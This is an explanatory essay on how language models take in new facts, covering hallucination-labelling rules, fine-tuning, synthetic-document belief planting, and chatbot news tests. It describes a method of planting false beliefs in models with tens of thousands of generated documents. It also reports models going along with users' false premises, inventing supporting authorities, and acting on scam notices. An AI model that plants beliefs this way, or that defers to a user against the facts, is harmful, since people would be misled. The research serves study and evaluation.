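A developer who trains a model for factuality needs a rule for which answers fail. Two common rules treat new information very differently. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define them formally. Let A be the set of claims in an answer and R the reference answers in the test. An answer fails on **reference faithfulness** if

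some claim c in A has R ⊭ c

where R ⊭ c means that the reference doesn't support the claim. It fails on **factual correctness** if

some claim c in A has R ⊨ ¬c, or is specific, checkable and false

where R ⊨ ¬c means that the reference contradicts the claim. Suppose the question is who painted the *Mona Lisa* and the reference is "Leonardo da Vinci":

| Answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
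|---|---|---|
| "Leonardo da Vinci" | Pass | Pass |
| "Leonardo da Vinci. It hangs in the Louvre." | Fail | Pass |
| "Leonardo da Vinci. It hangs in the Prado." | Fail | Fail |
| "Michelangelo" | Fail | Fail |

The rules differ only on the second answer, which adds something true that the reference doesn't mention. New information is often true but missing from the reference.

Valjakka and colleagues measured how much the choice between judging faithfulness and judging correctness matters. They gave three small open models 300 questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA (which requires combining several facts). One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, and a second independently labelled 300 of them, with a kappa of 0.81. Seven model judges then labelled the same answers, once with a prompt based on faithfulness and once with one based on correctness.

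OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the most extreme judge. Of the 499 answers that the person had marked correct, it rejected 381 (76%) with the faithfulness prompt and 76 (15%) with the correctness prompt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less, from 84 rejections to 54, apparently because it interpreted the faithfulness prompt more leniently. But GPT-5.4 also accepted 47 of the 401 false answers with the correctness prompt, up from only 4 with the faithfulness prompt.

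To test whether extra detail was causing the false alarms, Valjakka and colleagues removed it from a set of answers and had them judged again for faithfulness. The share of correct answers that the judge wrongly rejected fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. The published figures imply a drop from 73 to 32 out of 138 correct answers. True but unreferenced detail therefore caused more than half of the false alarms, but not all of them.

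Valjakka and colleagues didn't train a model on either rule, so the effects of doing so can only be inferred. Training with a faithfulness reward and a stored reference should lead a model to leave out anything the reference lacks, including true news, which can make it too closed to new facts. If the reference is a page the model has just retrieved, the same training can make it too trusting, because it should learn to repeat what the page says even when that is false.

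A correctness reward wouldn't penalise true news in principle, although a judge with outdated knowledge might. Even a perfect judge gives no extra reward for new information, so the bare answer "Leonardo da Vinci" is always the safest. To teach a model to accept new facts, a developer would need questions whose correct answers are new, with current labels, as well as questions about false news so that the model doesn't learn to believe everything.

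### What happens when developers train facts into a model

Developers have tried to train models to make fewer factual errors since at least 2023. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, for example, trained a small Llama 2 model on pairs of its own answers, favouring the one with more accurate claims. This cut errors in biographies by more than half compared with the ordinary chat version. Such training mostly helps a model make better use of information it already contains. Amatya and colleagues found that the choice of evaluation changed scores more than any of five training methods did, which is a reason to treat such gains cautiously.

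Teaching a model new facts proved harder. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Google model on questions and answers, varying how many contained facts the model didn't know. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about things it had known before. This may be because training a model to give answers it has no basis for teaches it to make them up. Stopping the training early prevented most of these added errors, but the model then learned few of the new facts.

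More recent work teaches a model a fact through thousands of documents instead of a few questions. In synthetic document fine-tuning, one model writes news articles, textbook passages and academic papers that all assume the fact is true, and the developer trains another model on them. Researchers mostly use the method to plant false beliefs for safety experiments, but the results are still informative here because nothing in training marks which documents are true.

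Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to plant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, with 40,000 documents per fact. They then tested how deeply the model held each belief by checking whether it used the fact in related tasks (such as writing code for an oven after learning that cakes bake at 450°F), whether it kept the belief when challenged, and whether its internal activity looked the same as for true facts it had already learned. For the strictest version of the internal check, they planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained detectors, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones.

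| Kind of false fact | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dated after the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025 | Belief usually held, and the probes couldn't detect any of these facts |
| Recent but before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Belief usually held, and the probes missed three of five |
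| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Belief usually held, but the probes detected the facts |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | The model used it in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text |

The model's resistance to a claim depended on how plausible the claim was, not on whether it was true. That's encouraging for established science, because a model won't easily accept a claim that contradicts what it learned about gravity, but less so for news, because it may accept a false report about last month's summit as easily as a true one.

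The experiment also showed a small version of the Maduro problem. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events from after the cutoff, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and planted the claim that they hadn't happened. The original model often favored the false version even before any claims were planted, because it seemed more plausible.

Most of the false beliefs were hard to dislodge after training. Slocum and colleagues told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should reason from common sense, but this lowered its belief only slightly. In another test, a second model argued against the planted fact for four turns and pointed out contradictions. The trained model usually kept its belief and sometimes argued for it with invented details from the documents. Longer reasoning didn't help either. Qwen3-32B, a separate reasoning model, brought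 up the usual advice of 350°F for cakes in its reasoning but still chose 450°F.

By contrast, a model given the false fact in its prompt used it in ordinary tasks but often abandoned it under pressure. This is an advantage for news, because a developer can correct a prompt or a search result in seconds, whereas a model may keep a mistake from its training data despite a good argument against it.

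Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to combine the two approaches. They trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about roughly ten thousand false facts, each preceded by a tag containing the fact, to make the model treat whatever appears in the tag as its own knowledge. On simple questions about facts it had never trained on, the model did this in 9% of answers before this training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after 10,000. It abandoned these beliefs under push-back more often than models abandoned beliefs learned by training on a single fact, and obvious falsehoods held up worst.

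Sutradhar and Roger's measure of success would be wrong for a news chatbot. They wanted the model to present the fact as its own knowledge, so an answer failed if it mentioned that the fact came from the prompt. Facts dated after the cutoff did worst on most tests because the model kept attributing them to the prompt, but news readers would usually want that attribution. The trained model also invented supporting authorities and dismissed the true account as outdated, so a model trained to accept updates may learn to treat anything it is told as an update.

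Sutradhar and Roger also asked the models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional. As a side effect, models trained heavily on one false fact became worse at telling the two apart. The model trained on thousands of tagged facts kept most of this ability, perhaps because its training also included true facts, empty tags and ordinary instructions.

### How chatbots handle same-day news

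Fine-tuning a model every time something happens would be slow and risky, so commercial chatbots rely on search for new facts. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. On each of 14 days in February 2026, the researchers wrote 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reporting in six languages. Six chatbots answered all 2,100 questions with web search turned on. On four of the days, the researchers also gave four of the chatbots 25 questions containing a subtle false premise.

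| Chatbot | Ordinary questions: correct | False-premise questions: correct | False premises flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

Four of the six models got more than 90% of the ordinary questions right. The questions covered details such as the host city of peace talks, usually published within the previous 24 hours. Newer models have since replaced all six, so these scores probably understate how well current models answer ordinary questions.

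The multiple-choice format helped the chatbots. Suzgun and colleagues repeated the test on one day in April, with and without answer options. Accuracy fell from 87% to about 70% when the chatbots had to write their own answers, though their ranking stayed the same. Three models graded the written answers and nearly always agreed, but no human checked the grades.

On the questions from the US and Canada service, the models scored only 51% to 61% without search, compared with 89% to 97% when they could search. Even the lower scores overstate what the models knew, because some guesses would be correct. With five options, a model that knows the answer to 46% of the questions and guesses the rest at random scores about 57%. Much of the 46% is probably informed guesswork too, because a new story often involves familiar people and places.

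Suzgun and colleagues also had three models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 71.5% of them, the chatbot had found nothing useful or had found a related page with different details. In only 8.2%, or about 1% of all answers, had it overridden good evidence with its own reasoning or prior beliefs, though Gemini 3 Pro did this more than the others. All three models agreed on only 55% of the errors, so the categories are rough. Still, the results suggest that chatbots seldom reject new facts once they have found a good source. The usual problem, as the Tow Center suspected in the Maduro case, is that they don't find one.

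Some errors depend on the labelling rule. A BBC Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, while English sources gave 10–12%. A chatbot that answered 10% was wrong by the BBC's figure but may have correctly reported a different measure. Another article rounded the length of the India–Bangladesh border to 2,500 miles, and the test scored answers literally against that number, although the usual figure of 4,096 km is more exact. On questions like these, the scores measure agreement with the BBC more than accuracy.

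### When the question contains the mistake

The four chatbots scored much lower on the false-premise questions than on ordinary questions from the same days, where they got 88% to 96% right. One altered question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article gave 53% but attributed the figure to a different organisation, the Center for Progressive Reform. The options included 53% and "Insufficient information to answer".

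Noticing the mistake and giving the right answer are separate steps. The chatbot has to compare the premise with what it finds to notice the mistake, then find the true facts and choose the option that fits them. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), written by two of the study's authors, reports that Claude flagged 78% of the false premises but answered only 46% of the questions correctly. It therefore got at least 32 of the 100 questions wrong after spotting the problem. Grok answered at least 11 correctly without flagging anything.

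Suzgun and colleagues attribute Grok's result to strong retrieval, which often found the right facts even when Grok hadn't noticed the false premise. The test's format is another possible explanation, because if the correct option is usually "Insufficient information", a chatbot can score a point just by failing to find a match. A chatbot can also lose a point for a useful answer. For example, "53%, but that figure comes from the Center for Progressive Reform" would be a good reply to someone who asked the Project 2025 question in conversation, but choosing 53% on the test counts as wrong even if the chatbot explains the mistake.

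The format can't explain all of GPT-5's result, because the model also failed to flag 64% of the false premises. In the earlier calculation's terms, it gave the user's word far more weight than 5 to 1. ChatGPT, from the same company, made the opposite error in its denial about Maduro. Making chatbots more sceptical in general would therefore fix the first error but worsen the second.

A model can know a fact and still fail to correct a user who gets it wrong. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) tested three older models on the positions of German parties, taken from the Wahl-O-Mat voter guide. They asked direct questions, such as whether the far-right AfD favoured permanent border controls, which it did. They also asked loaded questions, such as whether voters resented the fact that the AfD did *not* favour such controls.

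GPT-4o answered about 77% of the direct questions correctly, but it rejected the false premise in only 38.1% of its replies to loaded questions. It accepted the premise in 41.4%, and the rest were unclear. Even when GPT-4o had answered all six related direct questions correctly, it rejected the false premise every time on only about 53% of the loaded questions.

Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models imitate people's reluctance to contradict each other. Consistent with this, GPT-4o got 89.5% of direct questions right when the correct answer was "yes" but only 63.6% when it was "no". It was also more willing to reject false premises about the AfD than about other parties, even when its knowledge was weak.

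But these results can't show whether GPT-4o was good at recognising falsehoods or just suspicious of certain questions. Finding out would also require loaded questions with true premises. Lachenmaier and colleagues collected answers to such questions but didn't analyse them.

### Old and new documents side by side

Searching doesn't remove the problem either, because a search can return last year's page alongside today's. In *HOH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a large test of this from monthly copies of Wikipedia. When an article changed, as it did when the basketball player Russell Westbrook moved from the Los Angeles Clippers to the Denver Nuggets, they kept both versions and wrote a question whose answer had changed. They tested three open models on 10,000 of these questions, giving the models the date of each passage and telling them to prefer the most recent information.

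| Model | Current passage and one irrelevant passage | The same, plus one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% correct, 4% harmful | 81% correct, 14% harmful |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% correct, 5% harmful | 67% correct, 19% harmful |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80% correct, 4% harmful | 54% correct, 20% harmful |

"Harmful" here means wrong or misleading. In the remaining answers, the model expressed uncertainty. Adding more irrelevant passages hardly affected the largest model, so its main difficulty was the outdated text rather than the amount of text.

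The order of the passages also mattered. The largest model did best when the newest passage came first, getting 88% right, compared with 74% when it came last. The smallest model did better with the newest passage last, getting 64% right, compared with 41% when it came first. A model that weighed the dates properly would give the same answer in either order. A similar problem appeared in Polistemics, the test of party positions, where models given contradictory passages sometimes reported only the first one.

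Filtering out old pages before the model sees them can also remove useful ones. Without any preference for recent pages, Ouyang and colleagues' search engine returned a useful page among its top five results for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. Favouring recent pages reduced the share of questions with an outdated page to 50%, but also reduced the share with a useful page to 70%. Many facts haven't changed for years, and the best page about them may be old.

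New text can also make a model wrong about past facts it would otherwise get right. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could answer a question such as who was US president in July 2007 after reading a paragraph about Donald Trump's election in 2024. GPT-4o's accuracy on such questions fell from 72% without any text to 57% with the later paragraph. Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 55% to 27%, and it usually gave the name in the paragraph. A model trained only to prefer the latest information would probably make this mistake more often.

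All of these models are old or small, and current chatbots may handle dates much better. The tests still identify the skill a developer should train, which is matching each fact to the period the question is about.

### The test that would measure both goals

The two goals seem largely compatible on ordinary questions. When a chatbot searches and finds a good source, it usually accepts the new information without having to forget anything. It's probably best for a model to keep lasting facts in its weights, look up recent ones, and learn in training when to search and how much to trust what it finds. Meeting both goals is much harder when the user is mistaken, sources disagree, or a true report is so surprising that it looks like a hoax.

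Most of the tests above measure only one kind of error. A chatbot that answered "Insufficient information" to everything would do very well on the false-premise questions, and one that believed every page would do well on ordinary news. A paired test would use equal numbers of true and false surprising stories and report both results. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Accepts true surprising news | Accepts false surprising news | Difference |
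|---|---|---|---|
| Denies nearly everything | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| Believes nearly everything | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Weighs the evidence | 90% | 10% | 80 points |

The first model would score higher on a test with only false stories, and the second on a test with only true ones. The difference between the two rates shows that neither model performs well.

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test of models' actions rather than their beliefs. They wrote 196 false notices, such as payment requests and schedule changes, and paired each with a legitimate notice from the same fictional organisation. Five models could respond with simulated tools, for example by making a payment.

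A simple warning about misinformation reduced the share of false notices that Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on from 29% to 7%. But the share of legitimate notices it acted on also fell, from 89% to 48%, so the difference between the two shrank from 60 points to 41. For Gemma 2 27B, an older open model, the difference grew from 27 points to 40. The results for false notices alone would have made the warning look like a clear success for Gemini.

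The study also shows why a test should measure behaviour as well as opinions. The models rated each notice's credibility before acting but, depending on the model, still acted on 27% to 99% of the false notices they had rated untrustworthy. Leaving out the rating step increased harmful actions by 15 points on average. When Kanaan and colleagues trained two small models on 249 false notices and 249 genuine ones, the models acted on fewer real scams and false claims that they hadn't seen in training. The training protected them less without the rating step, and how much it harmed legitimate tasks varied between the two models.

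For news, testers would need to pair true and false stories that are equally surprising. Otherwise, a model could succeed by rejecting whatever sounds odd. Testers could ask a model whose training ended before both events to estimate how likely each was, then pair stories with similar estimates. The belief ratings that Guo and colleagues collected come fairly close to this design, but they covered six times as many false claims as true ones, and the models couldn't search.

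Each story should appear with several levels of evidence: the user's word alone, one reliable report, two independent reports, and several sites that copied the same unreliable source. A good model would change its answer between these conditions roughly as Bayes' rule requires. If it has only the user's word and can't search, it should reply that it can't confirm the story, and testers should record that reply separately from a denial. As with any breaking news, testers should collect the answers immediately and finalize the labels later.

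With 200 pairs, the standard error of the difference for the best model in the table would be about 3 points, small enough to detect a large change after training. The testers should also ask the model about old, settled facts before and after training, and some of these questions should begin with a false claim. If the model accepts more true news but also starts agreeing that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the training has made it more likely to accept claims whether or not they are true.
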